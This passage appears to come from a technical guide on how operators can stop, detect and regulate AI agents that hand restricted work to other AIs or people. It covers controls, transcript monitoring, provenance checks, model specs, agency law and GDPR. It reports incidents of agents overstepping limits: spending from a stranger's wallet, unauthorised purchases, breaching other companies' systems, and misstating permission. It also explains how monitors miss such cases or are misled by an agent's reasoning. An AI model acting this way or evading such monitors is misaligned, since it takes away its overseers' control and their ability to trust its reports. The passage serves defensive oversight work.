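A limit on outgoing messages doesn't depend on knowing the recipient. At about 350 tokens each, or 1,400 characters, the 400 complaints come to some 560,000 characters. If the retailer capped messages at 10,000 characters, including attachments and shared files, seven complaints would fit in each one:

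400 ÷ 7 ≈ 57.1, so the agent would need 58 messages

With a further cap of 20 messages a day, sending all the complaints would take three days. This resembles a less demanding option that Lampson suggested for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much a channel can carry.

The caps can't be tighter than the agent's ordinary work allows. An agent that also answers 60 customers a day needs a cap of at least 60 messages, so the whole complaints job would fit within one day's allowance. That would leave only two messages for customers, and someone would probably notice. But no practical size limit would stop a small request, such as translating one paragraph, because it is no longer than a normal email.

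Caps also don't affect the spreadsheet function, because a formula isn't an outgoing message. The retailer would need a separate limit on the AI function.

### Approval of outgoing messages

Unlike an address filter, a person who approves an agent's messages can judge what each one asks for. An email that says "please summarise the attached 400 complaints" is easy to recognise as delegation, but the reviewer also has to check all the ordinary mail around it. If the agent sends 60 messages a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, approval takes half an hour a day, and the reviewer may soon stop reading closely.

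OpenAI reduces this burden by letting another model make some of the decisions. In the setup it describes for its own staff, an approval subagent receives the planned action and recent context, and can approve low-risk actions without interrupting anyone. A request for a summary would probably look low-risk to the subagent unless its instructions mentioned the ban. An operator who bans subagents would also have to make an exception for this one.

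The software has to recognise which actions need approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can ask for approval when a connected tool advertises side effects, and always asks when the tool advertises a destructive one. A tool that takes in complaints and returns a summary might accurately advertise no side effects. An operator who wants to control delegation should therefore base approval requirements on what data a tool sends out as well as what it changes.

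Approval can fail even for an obvious action such as a purchase. *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (Washington Post, 2025) describes how a reporter asked an OpenAI agent to find cheap eggs. The agent bought a dozen and paid a person to deliver them, for $31 in all. The AI Incident Database lists the purchase as unauthorised and notes that it happened despite a safety protocol.

### Spending limits

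A spending limit works best against expensive help, and model work is cheap. A $50 limit would exclude a person who reads every complaint for $400 but allow a freelancer who offers to finish by evening for $20. The limit has to be close to zero to stop the cheap options.

An agent with a spending limit of zero can still delegate to AI through free accounts, existing subscriptions and helpful colleagues. A budget also restricts only the money that the operator has given the agent. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* reports that an OpenAI agent, which had no funded wallet and no permission to spend, paid network fees from a stranger's test wallet.

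### The controls applied to the 400 complaints

The table shows what each control would do by itself. "Open" means that the route remains available if the other party accepts the work.

| Control | AI function in Sheets | Hosted agent by email | Remote agent over A2A | Freelance worker | Legitimate work lost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Remove model providers' keys | Open | Open | Open | Open | Any of the agent's own tools that need a model |
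| Block known AI websites | Open | Open if an account already exists | Closed only for listed sites | Open | Reading AI companies' websites |
| Allow only Sheets and company mail | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed | Web research and replies to customers |
| Turn off AI features | Closed | Open | Open | Open | Staff use, if the setting covers everyone |
| Make every tool read-only | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Editing the sheet and sending any message |
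| Cap messages at 10,000 characters and 20 a day | Open | Slower | Slower | Slower | Long attachments and busy days |
| Approve each outgoing message | Open | Closed if the reviewer refuses | Closed if the reviewer refuses | Closed if the reviewer refuses | Staff time and quick replies |
| Allow no spending | Open | Open with a free or existing account | Open with a free or existing account | Closed | All purchases |
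| Use a closed environment | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Everything that needs an outside party |

Five of the nine controls leave open the spreadsheet function and at least one other route, so the retailer would have to combine several controls. Turning off AI features and limiting the agent to Sheets and company mail would close all four routes, but the agent could still ask a colleague for help.

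A closed environment is the better choice for this job. The complaints are text that the agent can read itself, and nothing in the task requires an outside party. The retailer loses very little by giving the agent one file and collecting another.

### What a closed environment guarantees

Whenever an agent can send free text to an outside party, the operator has to know that party and everyone behind it to rule out delegation. Only a closed environment can fully guarantee that no delegation happens, and that requires giving up all outside contact.

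Few environments are completely closed. Anthropic points out that even when Claude Code is isolated, the user's prompts and the files Claude reads still go to the provider. The operator can run a model on its own machines or trust the provider, as Lampson trusted the part of the operating system that no customer could confine. The employee who collects the summary is an outside party too. If the summary includes a request to check some figures with a chatbot and put the answer in the agent's folder, and she does so, the agent has a route to the chatbot through her.

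The guarantee also depends on the isolation working. For example, if Claude Code's sandbox can't start because a component is missing, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Anthropic provides a setting that prevents the program from starting in that case, and an operator who relies on the sandbox should turn it on.

Capable agents can also get around restrictions. Before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents took unauthorised actions against another company's systems, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other companies' environments. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can work around technical controls when safeguards are inadequate.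 These agents were doing security tests, which reward finding weaknesses, so an agent that summarises complaints is much less likely to try this. But an operator still can't assume that an agent has no network access just because access is turned off in the settings.

### Why an incomplete ban can still be useful

A ban can be worth having even if it leaves some routes open. An agent that needs a quick summary may give up on outside help if getting it takes three days and 58 messages, especially when it can read the complaints itself. A cap also limits the damage from any help that gets through, because a vendor that receives seven complaints can't lose the other 393.

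Blocking may push agents towards routes that remain open, however. Take the earlier example of 300 attempts in 10,000 jobs, and suppose that the operator's controls stop 80% of them. If the blocked agents give up, 60 attempts succeed. If half of the 240 blocked agents go on to find an open route, another 120 succeed:

60 + 120 = 180

The ban would then have reduced outside help by 40%, not 80%. Nobody has measured how often agents switch this way. In Kouremetis and colleagues' puzzle experiments, strict instructions curbed one kind of cheating but not another, which gives some reason for concern.

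The operator would also learn from the 240 blocked attempts that its agents are looking for help. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* distinguishes proactive control, which limits what a program can do, from reactive control, which records who is responsible for an action. A good block does some of both. When GitHub's firewall stops a request from Copilot, it adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that made the request. OpenAI can export a log of the network requests that its proxy allowed or refused, which a reviewer can later use as a starting point.

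The spreadsheet function leaves entries in an administrator's log. If the retailer turns it off, the agent may ask a colleague instead, and any chatbot she uses leaves no record that the retailer can check. It may be better for operators to permit one well-recorded helper and block the rest, because an agent with an approved way to get a summary has less reason to look for another.

Records help only if someone acts on them. According to Axios, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on June 27, and the on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) counts 19 cases on the company's disclosure page. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them.

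## Reading agent transcripts for outsourced work

An operator who leaves some routes open can check afterwards whether an agent used them by reading its transcript, which normally contains the message the agent sent to hand off the work and the answer it got back. However, most of an agent's messages don't hand off any work, and one outsourced job may take up only two of several hundred entries.

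### Signs of a task-shaped request

An agent that gives work to a stranger has to explain what it wants, which makes the request fairly recognisable. A reviewer can look for five signals:

- The message contains a self-contained brief, which a reader could follow without knowing anything else about the agent's job.
- It includes the source material, either pasted in or attached.
- It asks for a particular output, such as one sentence per complaint or a table with three columns.
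- The agent then waits, perhaps by checking its mailbox several times or turning to other work.
- The text that comes back goes into the agent's final product with little change.

Suppose the retailer's agent sends four messages in one morning. It writes to a hosted agent: "I've attached 400 customer complaints. Please group them by theme, count each group and send back a one-page report." It asks a software vendor's support desk why an export stops at row 350. It sends the company database a query that counts March complaints by product. It tells a colleague that a draft report is in the shared folder and asks whether the courier figures match hers.

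| Signal | Request for a report | Support question | Database query | Note to a colleague |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Self-contained brief | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Source material included | Yes | No | No | No, only a pointer to the draft |
| Particular output requested | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Wait | Minutes | Perhaps hours | Almost none | Perhaps hours |
| Reply used with little change | Yes | No | Yes | No |

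The database query has three of the five signals, but it isn't delegation to a model, because the query completely determines the answer and the database only counts. That would change if the query called a function such as Snowflake's `AI_COMPLETE`. The support question gets the agent a fact it needs for its own work. The colleague is checking figures in a report the agent wrote. Asking her to write the courier section, however, would be task-shaped.

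No single signal is conclusive, and some messages remain ambiguous even after checking all five. For example, "Could you have a look at these?" with a file attached might be a request for an opinion or for the whole job. The reply is usually better evidence of which was meant than the request itself.

### How a review works

A review can start with a program that searches every tool call for fixed patterns. For the retailer, these might include a long message or an attachment sent to an outside address, a formula that begins with `=AI(`, a query that calls a model, an A2A request, or a payment. Such rules take little enough compute to run on every transcript. They should be broad, because later steps can discard false alarms but can't recover transcripts the rules missed.

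A model then reads the flagged transcripts. It needs the definition of a task-shaped request, the operator's actual rule and some examples of innocent messages. It should name the step that led to its verdict so that someone can check it. Kouremetis and colleagues, who studied cheating on security puzzles, instead had a model read all 1,518 transcripts before they applied pattern rules. The model did well on short transcripts but overlooked signs of cheating in those with more than 100 messages, such as a suspicious file search around step 200. They added the rules for this reason, then had the model look again at any action that only the rules had flagged.

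Many of those disagreements were false alarms from the rules. A command that reads a secret file might be cheating, or it might be part of the attack the puzzle called for, and both would match the same pattern. Outsourcing raises the same problem, since an email with 400 complaints attached could be going to a vendor's agent or to the retailer's own lawyer.

The next step compares the text that came in with the final product. Suppose the agent hands in a 600-word report. It contains 593 runs of eight consecutive words:

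600 − 8 + 1 = 593

A program can check how many of those runs also appear in an email, web page or other tool result that the agent received earlier. It should leave out the complaints themselves, because a good report may quote them. If 540 of the 593 runs (91%) appear in a reply from Manus, the agent almost certainly didn't write the report.

An agent may properly copy a returns policy from the company's website, so a high match alone doesn't prove delegation. Agents also often rewrite what they receive, so a low match doesn't rule it out. A model could compare the order of the points and the figures instead of the exact words, but this would produce more false alarms. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well such comparisons detect outsourced work by agents.

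Finally, a person should review the remaining cases, with the outgoing message, the reply and the matching passages side by side, and decide whether the agent handed over work and whether the operator's rule forbade it. Kouremetis and colleagues had people resolve the remaining disagreements and spot-check verdicts the judge gave with only medium confidence.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose an operator has 100,000 transcripts, and 100 of them contain outsourced work. A monitor catches 80% of those cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts:

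100 × 0.80 = 80 correct flags

99,900 × 0.01 = 999 false flags

80 ÷ (80 + 999) ≈ 7%

The monitor correctly clears 99% of the innocent transcripts, yet roughly 13 of every 14 flags are false, because there are so many innocent transcripts that a 1% error rate produces more false flags than there are real cases.

A second stage can remove most of the false flags. Anthropic's risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview reports that one of the company's monitors flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it read, and a second stage filtered out 95% of those flags. When Anthropic planted five transcripts of simulated misbehaviour in a day's traffic, the second stage surfaced four of them.

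Nearly all of Anthropic's flags were presumably false, so it is reasonable to apply the 95% to the false flags in the example and the four-in-five figure to the correct ones:

80 × 0.80 = 64 correct flags

999 × 0.05 ≈ 50 false flags

64 ÷ (64 + 50) ≈ 56%

There are now 114 flags to read instead of 1,079, and more than half of the 114 are correct. Anthropic's researchers manually review about 50 transcripts a week, so the shorter list would take them a little over two weeks and the longer one about five months. But the review now misses 36 of the 100 real cases, compared with 20 before.

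The result depends heavily on how common outsourcing is:

| Transcripts with outsourced work, out of 100,000 | Flags after one stage | Share correct | Flags after two stages | Share correct |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10 | 1,008 | 0.8% | 56 | 11% |
| 100 | 1,079 | 7% | 114 | 56% |
| 3,000 | 3,370 | 71% | About 1,970 | 98% |

If outsourcing were as common as in the last row, one stage might be enough. But no published study has measured how often restricted agents seek outside help, so an operator can't know in advance which row applies.

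The calculation also assumes that the second stage makes different mistakes from the first. A second model with the same instructions might well accept the same false flags. Comparing texts is a better second stage in this respect, because it uses evidence that the first reader may not have considered.

Operators should check whether a quoted error rate applies to a transcript or to a single step. The transcripts in Kouremetis and colleagues' study averaged 56 tool calls. If a monitor judged each call separately, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it would flag a large share of innocent transcripts:

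1 − 0.99^56 ≈ 43%

False alarms tend to cluster in the same transcripts, so the real share would probably be lower, but still far above 1%.

### Measuring what a monitor misses

An operator can count false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts. Counting missed cases is much harder. In the two-stage example, 36 outsourced jobs remain among almost 99,900 unflagged transcripts. Someone who read 1,000 of those at random would find 0.36 cases on average, and would most likely find none.

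Planting known cases works better. The retailer could tell some agents in a test account to outsource a job, mix their transcripts with ordinary ones and count how many the review finds. However, a handful of planted cases is too few. If the review finds four out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 28% to 99%. If it finds 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%.

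The planted cases also have to resemble the behaviour that matters. Anthropic reports two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview accidentally deleted many jobs on a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both, but the pipeline didn't bring them to a researcher's attention, probably because the second stage concentrates on the most dangerous behaviour. A forbidden request for a summary is much milder than a mass deletion, so a company that extends an existing safety monitor to cover outsourcing should make sure that later filters don't discard such cases as harmless.

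### OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents

OpenAI uses an automated system to review transcripts of the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system had run for five months by March 2026 and had covered tens of millions of agent sessions. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews the full conversation, including tool calls and written reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It assigns each suspicious case a category and severity level, and people see only the cases that look problematic.

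No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden plan. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million sessions, there was at most one moderate alert for every 20,000. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would have produced about 200,000 flags on 20 million sessions, so either OpenAI's monitor must be much more selective or the 1,000 must exclude many minor flags.

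For outsourced work, the minor flags could be the relevant ones. The monitor checks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intentions or company rules, and asking a vendor for a summary wouldn't register as a conflict unless the monitor had information about a ban on delegation. The monitor reads the agent's instructions, so it could detect a ban written there, but it might miss one that the operator enforced only by removing the delegation tool.

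OpenAI says that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, as well as others that they hadn't. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since employees report only what they notice. The company acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in ordinary traffic, and that some kinds of misbehaviour may be easier to detect than others. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly from unusual or local setups, is outside the monitor's coverage, but that could still be nearly 20,000 of 20 million sessions.

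A review may also come too late, even if it happens within 30 minutes, because Manus often finishes a task in less than 15. By the time the retailer learned about the email, the vendor would have the complaints and the agent would probably have the report.

### The incident that Anthropic's first scan missed

Anthropic's search of its own records shows how a review can fail before anyone reads a transcript. The search began on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs of security tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. By July 24 it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained access to real organisations' systems.

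A fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for the relevant material, and that this search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling records for METR, and found the incident when they scanned the transcripts.

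A more accurate monitor wouldn't have helped, because it never received the transcript. The error rates in the previous calculations apply only to transcripts that the operator collects. If the retailer reviews its main agent's logs but forgets those of an agent that another department set up, the detection rate for the second agent is zero.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including subagent logs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude read those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The retailer could likewise list every agent and log before deciding which transcripts a model should read.

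Some logs may not exist. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report of the same name, describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored automatically. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task, and outdated instructions led it to start subagents with their permission checks turned off. The commentary also notes that the security incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in a part of its traffic that monitors sampled at only 0.2%.

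Sampling is especially poor at finding outsourced work. An agent that cheats for hours gives a monitor many chances to notice, but one that emails a file to a vendor may need only one step. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a monitor would read that step about once in 500 cases. The retailer should therefore run its low-compute rules on every outgoing message and use sampling for the rest of the transcript.

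### Reviewers can be persuaded or grow tired

An agent's written justifications may mislead a monitor that reads them. Anthropic ran an existing monitor on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to a public site. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor flagged about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

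In another of the incidents, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't recognised it and written about it in its reasoning. An operator could run the monitor on each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and keep the flags from both. This would produce more false alarms and roughly double the reading. In the retailer's case, the version without reasoning would show a file going to an outside company, however the agent had justified sending it.

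Human reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say why, but a reviewer who sees 13 false flags for every real one could easily start dismissing them all. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The retailer could require a short written reason for each dismissal.

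### What the transcript leaves out

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. With indirect delegation, most of that evidence is in someone else's records, so even a perfect reader of the first agent's transcript would learn only that the agent sent out a task and received a report.

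Even the exchange is hard to recognise when an embedded AI feature returns its answer as plain data or an MCP tool has a neutral name. The retailer can deal with some of these cases by keeping a list of the AI features in its approved software and writing a rule for each, but the list will miss any feature a vendor adds without notice.

Readers can't rely on the agent's written reasoning to fill these gaps. UK AISI found that when models cheated, they often didn't reason about it in writing. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems, including informative written reasoning, are weakening.

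### Asking the agent how it produced each result

The operator can ask the agent to show where each result came from instead of searching for signs of outside help. A general question works poorly. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access a real company's system, the model answered yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered that system, the model admitted every time that the permission did not cover it. Claude Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. A model's account of its own conduct can therefore depend on how the question is worded and who the model thinks will see the answer.

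A request for checkable details is better. The retailer could require a provenance record, which names the source and the steps behind each result:

| Result | Source | Where the agent read it | How it produced the result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Summary 17 | Complaint 17 | Step 12 | The agent wrote it at step 13 |
| Summary 212 | Complaint 212, in Portuguese | Step 31 | The agent used a translation button at step 32 and wrote the summary at step 33 |
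| 61 complaints about couriers | The 400 summaries | Step 58 | A script counted them at step 59 |

A program can compare the record with the transcript. For the first row, it checks that the text of complaint 17 appears in the result of step 12 and that the summary first appears in the agent's own output at step 13. If the summary first appears in an incoming email, the record is wrong. This check doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, as long as the scaffold, not the agent, writes the transcript.

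Token counts are another check. The 400 complaints total about 140,000 tokens, and 400 one-sentence summaries of 25 tokens each total 10,000. If the retailer's usage records show that the agent read 20,000 tokens and wrote 1,500, it can't have read all the complaints or written all the summaries. This check would reveal the use of the spreadsheet function even though its answers look like plain data, because the agent might need fewer than 100 tokens to write one formula and copy it down the column.

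A token count too low to account for the summaries suggests that the agent didn't write them itself. A high count doesn't prove that it did, because its reasoning and other messages also use tokens. A short script can legitimately produce a long file, for example by sorting the complaints into a new order, but an ordinary script can't condense each complaint into a sensible sentence.

Provenance records are extra work for the agent, which may make mistakes in writing them. An agent that receives a vendor's summaries and rewrites them all could also produce a record that passes both checks. The reviewer would then have to rely on the agent's outgoing message, which is still in the transcript. If the agent used an AI feature without recognising it as one, the record would at least include the name of the tool that supplied the text.

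The retailer doesn't need this detail for every job. It could ask for full records on 20 of the 400 summaries, chosen after the agent has finished, and check those by hand. If the form also has a space to list outside help, an honest agent can report that it used the translation button without anyone searching for it. Reviewers can then concentrate on results whose records don't match the transcript.

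## Instructions, contracts and law

Reviewers need a rule to judge a transcript by, and a written rule can cover more than a filter can. A filter acts on destinations, so the operator has to know what every reachable party does. A rule can describe the act of having another AI or a person do the work, so it applies equally to a spreadsheet function, a vendor's mailbox and a freelancer the operator has never heard of. The agent is well placed to apply such a rule because it can take a message's purpose into account, while a filter can check only the address and text.

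An operator who sets a rule depends on the agent to obey it. Strict wording makes the agent more likely to obey but doesn't guarantee it. A rule also can't stop an agent from using an AI model that it doesn't recognise as AI.

### A vague ban and a precise one

The retailer might write: "Do not delegate this task to other agents." This rules out a subagent and a hosted agent. It leaves open whether a spreadsheet formula or a freelancer counts as an agent, and whether handing over 30 of the 400 complaints counts as delegating "this task". A more precise ban could read:

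> Read, sort and summarise the complaints yourself. Do not have any other AI model or any person do part of that work, whether through a subagent, a software feature, a message, a paid job or any other means. You may use the translation button for complaints that are not in English. Do not put complaint text anywhere except the complaints sheet and the translation window. You may ask colleagues for facts or look them up on the web, even if the search page shows an AI answer. If you can't tell whether a tool uses AI, ask the customer service manager before using it. If you can't finish within these rules, hand in what you have and list what is missing. List any outside help in your report. We have these rules because the complaints are private and we need to know who wrote each summary.

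| Case | Vague ban | Precise ban |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Start a subagent | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Email the file to a hosted agent | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fill a column with the AI function in Sheets | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Pay a freelancer to write the summaries | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Ask a colleague to condense 50 complaints | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Ask a colleague when a courier strike began | Probably allowed | Allowed |
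| Press the translation button | Unclear | Allowed, if the agent reports it |
| Read an AI answer above the search results | Unclear | Allowed, for facts |
| Use a summarising tool whose label doesn't mention AI | Unclear | The agent has to ask first |

The precise ban applies in the same way to the colleague who condenses 50 complaints whether or not she uses a chatbot, so the retailer doesn't need to know if she used one. The row about the unlabelled tool is the weakest, because an agent will ask only if it suspects that the tool contains a model.

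The reason at the end covers cases that nobody foresaw. If a vendor adds a "Group similar rows" button next month, the agent can work out that a model behind the button would make it harder to know who did the sorting. The instruction to hand in partial work also gives a stuck agent something it is permitted to do.

### Developers' own rules for their models

The retailer's ban goes to a model whose developer has already trained it to handle instructions in a certain way. OpenAI's public Model Spec, revised on October 29, 2026, describes how its models should behave. The revision comes close to a general rule on indirect delegation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi reports a new note that models should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or by other indirect means.

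Under that note, an agent that may not start subagents shouldn't email the same job to Manus. But the note applies to getting around a restriction, so the agent first has to work out the restriction's purpose. If the retailer banned subagents only to save money, using a spreadsheet function that costs nothing extra arguably doesn't get around the ban. If the retailer wanted to be able to read all the work, using the function does get around it. According to thezvi, the revised Spec also tells models to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions and to seek clarification as needed. He mentions no separate rule for outside AI services, so an operator who cares about them should name them in its instructions.

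Where the operator puts the ban also matters. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within both. If the retailer writes the ban into the application's standing instructions, an employee who later chats with the agent shouldn't be able to lift it.

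If the same employee gives both instructions, the later one normally overrides the earlier one, but only if she clearly means it to. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has told the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse later asks for a chocolate cake. The model should check with him and place the order if he confirms the exception. By analogy, "get this done by six, however you can" wouldn't cancel an earlier ban on outside help, and the agent should ask whether the ban still applies.

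OpenAI's other examples are stricter about limits. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a business trip for which the model has $4,000 and 24 hours, and must exceed neither, even if doing so would serve the user. In another example, a user wants the model to get a $150 change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit failure and ask whether the user will pay. An agent that can't finish the complaints alone is in much the same position. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

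Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude treats the subject as a matter of professional conduct. Anthropic wants Claude to stay within what its principals (the people or agents it works for) have asked and authorised. When Claude runs into an obstacle such as a denied permission, it should be wary of concluding that a safeguard doesn't apply. Anthropic considers it much better for Claude to report that it can't do the task than to subvert the safeguard. When Claude writes to other agents, Anthropic suggests asking whether the humans in charge would approve of the message if they fully understood it. A secret request for forbidden help would fail that test. The constitution has no specific rule on AI features in ordinary software or on hiring people who may use AI.

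Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. Under the draft, a model should fail a task that it can complete only by breaking the rules, according to Tom's Guide's *People matter more than AI*. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* adds that any violation counts as a failure, even if the output is good.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists more detailed duties. Models must stay within their authorised scope and use only the access a task needs. They must not bypass restrictions in their environment, hide traces of their actions from human auditors or continue autonomous work after their authorisation expires. The last duty is hard to apply to hosted agents. If the retailer's agent sets up a weekly job at a vendor and then shuts down, the work continues,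 but another company's model does it. Microsoft asked the public how the code should address multi-agent systems, so it evidently hadn't settled how to handle such cases.

The draft also bars models from communicating in ways people can't easily understand, including with other agents, as InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports. This rule helps people monitor what agents tell each other, but it wouldn't prevent outsourcing, because an agent could still request work in plain language, such as an email asking for 400 summaries. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but expected a revised version to guide development from 2027.

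Each of these documents covers only its developer's own models. A vendor's model that receives the complaints takes instructions from the vendor and its customers, and it cannot detect that the retailer told its own agent not to ask.

### Permissions that shrink at each handoff

Software can enforce part of a rule on delegation. In a common type of scheme, an agent can pass on only rights that it holds itself, and each delegate's budget comes out of its parent's. Suppose the retailer gives its agent access to all 400 complaints and $50. The agent gives a helper access to 200 complaints and $20, and the helper gives a translation agent the 30 complaints in Portuguese and $5. The three agents now hold:

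$30 + $15 + $5 = $50

However long the chain becomes, total spending can't exceed $50, and the translation agent can't open the other 370 complaints. Without the deduction, a rule that each delegate's limit be no higher than its parent's would let the agent give ten helpers $50 each, and together they could spend $500.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol that enforces the limits people set on their agents' payments. Each agent has an identity certificate signed by its owner, and chains of delegation can be up to five levels deep. Before each payment, the software checks eight things: the size of the payment, the time, the recipient's address, the blockchain, the type of operation, whether it is a first payment, the minimum balance and the budget. If a payment fails a check, the owner has to approve it on their own device. Raising a spending limit requires biometric confirmation.

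The agent never holds the signing key. It sends its request to a separate program, which reads the recipient and the amount from the payment itself instead of relying on the agent's description. The program signs only if the owner's policy allows the payment or the owner approves it.

Wang aims to automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while blocking or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones. If an agent attempted 1,000 payments, 10 of them unauthorised, software operating at exactly those rates would block nine of the unauthorised payments and block or escalate about 50 of the 990 legitimate ones. Both rates are untested hypotheses, for which Wang provides a test plan.

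Wang acknowledges that the guarantee fails if an agent can reach the signing functions without passing the checks. The larger problem for indirect delegation is that a permission scheme binds only the services that take part in it. Neither Manus nor a helpful colleague checks whether an email comes with a valid certificate. Wang's eight checks would probably catch a first payment to a freelancer, but none of them concerns what the money is for, and a free account or the AI function in Sheets requires no payment. Limits on access to the complaints also stop working once the agent has emailed the complaints to someone, because the recipient has a copy.

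### Authority to appoint a subagent

The law has long had rules for human agents who delegate their work. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of US common law, defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent agreed to do for someone else, the principal. An agent may appoint a subagent only with actual authority, which comes from what the principal has led the agent to believe, or apparent authority, which comes from what the principal has led an outsider to believe. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

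The previous *Restatement*, from 1958, covers cases where the principal hasn't mentioned delegation. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an agent may pass on mechanical tasks but not those that need discretion or the agent's special skill. For the complaints, copying rows into a new table would be mechanical, deciding on the main themes would need discretion, and translation would fall somewhere in between.

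The legal default is the reverse of a typical ban on subagents, which an agent may read as permitting anything the operator didn't mention. An operator can adopt the legal default in one sentence: "Do not pass on any work that needs judgement unless I have said you may."

The rule applies to AI agents only by analogy, because the 2006 *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. An AI agent therefore owes the retailer no legal duty, and outsiders may treat its orders as the retailer's own.

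Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. If the retailer's agent orders a report from a vendor against the retailer's instructions, the retailer may well owe the fee, because the vendor didn't know about those instructions. A vendor that knew about them would have a weaker claim.

A contract can extend the ban to people who never see the agent's instructions. The retailer's agreement with a software vendor could require written consent before any other company or model works on the retailer's data, and notice before the vendor adds a model to an existing tool. A freelancer's contract could include a similar clause. Customers rarely refuse to pay crowd workers who ignore such terms, but a vendor with a yearly contract has more to lose. In either case, the retailer needs evidence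 of a breach before it can act.

### Article 28 and other processors

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a stricter rule about passing work on. Under the GDPR, a controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is one that handles the data on a controller's behalf. If the GDPR applies to the retailer, the retailer is the controller of its customers' complaints, and a vendor that summarises them for the retailer is normally a processor.

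Article 28 governs each step of the chain. The retailer needs a binding contract with the processor that covers matters such as following the retailer's instructions, confidentiality, deleting or returning the data, and audits. The processor may not engage another processor without the retailer's prior written authorisation, which can be specific or general. If the authorisation is general, the processor must tell the retailer about any planned additions or replacements so that the retailer can object. The processor must also impose the same data protection duties on the next company, and it remains fully liable to the retailer if that company fails to meet them.

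In the earlier example, Feedback Analyst's owner would therefore need the retailer's authorisation before sending the 30 Portuguese complaints to a translation company. This requirement resembles the chain of responsibility that Tomašev and colleagues propose for AI agents, but regulators can already enforce the requirement. Fines for breaking Article 28 can reach €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

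Under the same article, the retailer engages a processor unlawfully if its agent emails the complaints to a vendor without such a contract, even if no employee decided to do so. Article 28 applies whether or not the recipient uses AI, so a freelancer who reads every complaint herself generally needs a contract too. Like the precise ban, it applies to an act and doesn't depend on a list of AI products. However, it covers only personal data, so it doesn't apply when an agent outsources the analysis of anonymous sales figures.

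### Subprocessor lists as evidence of embedded AI

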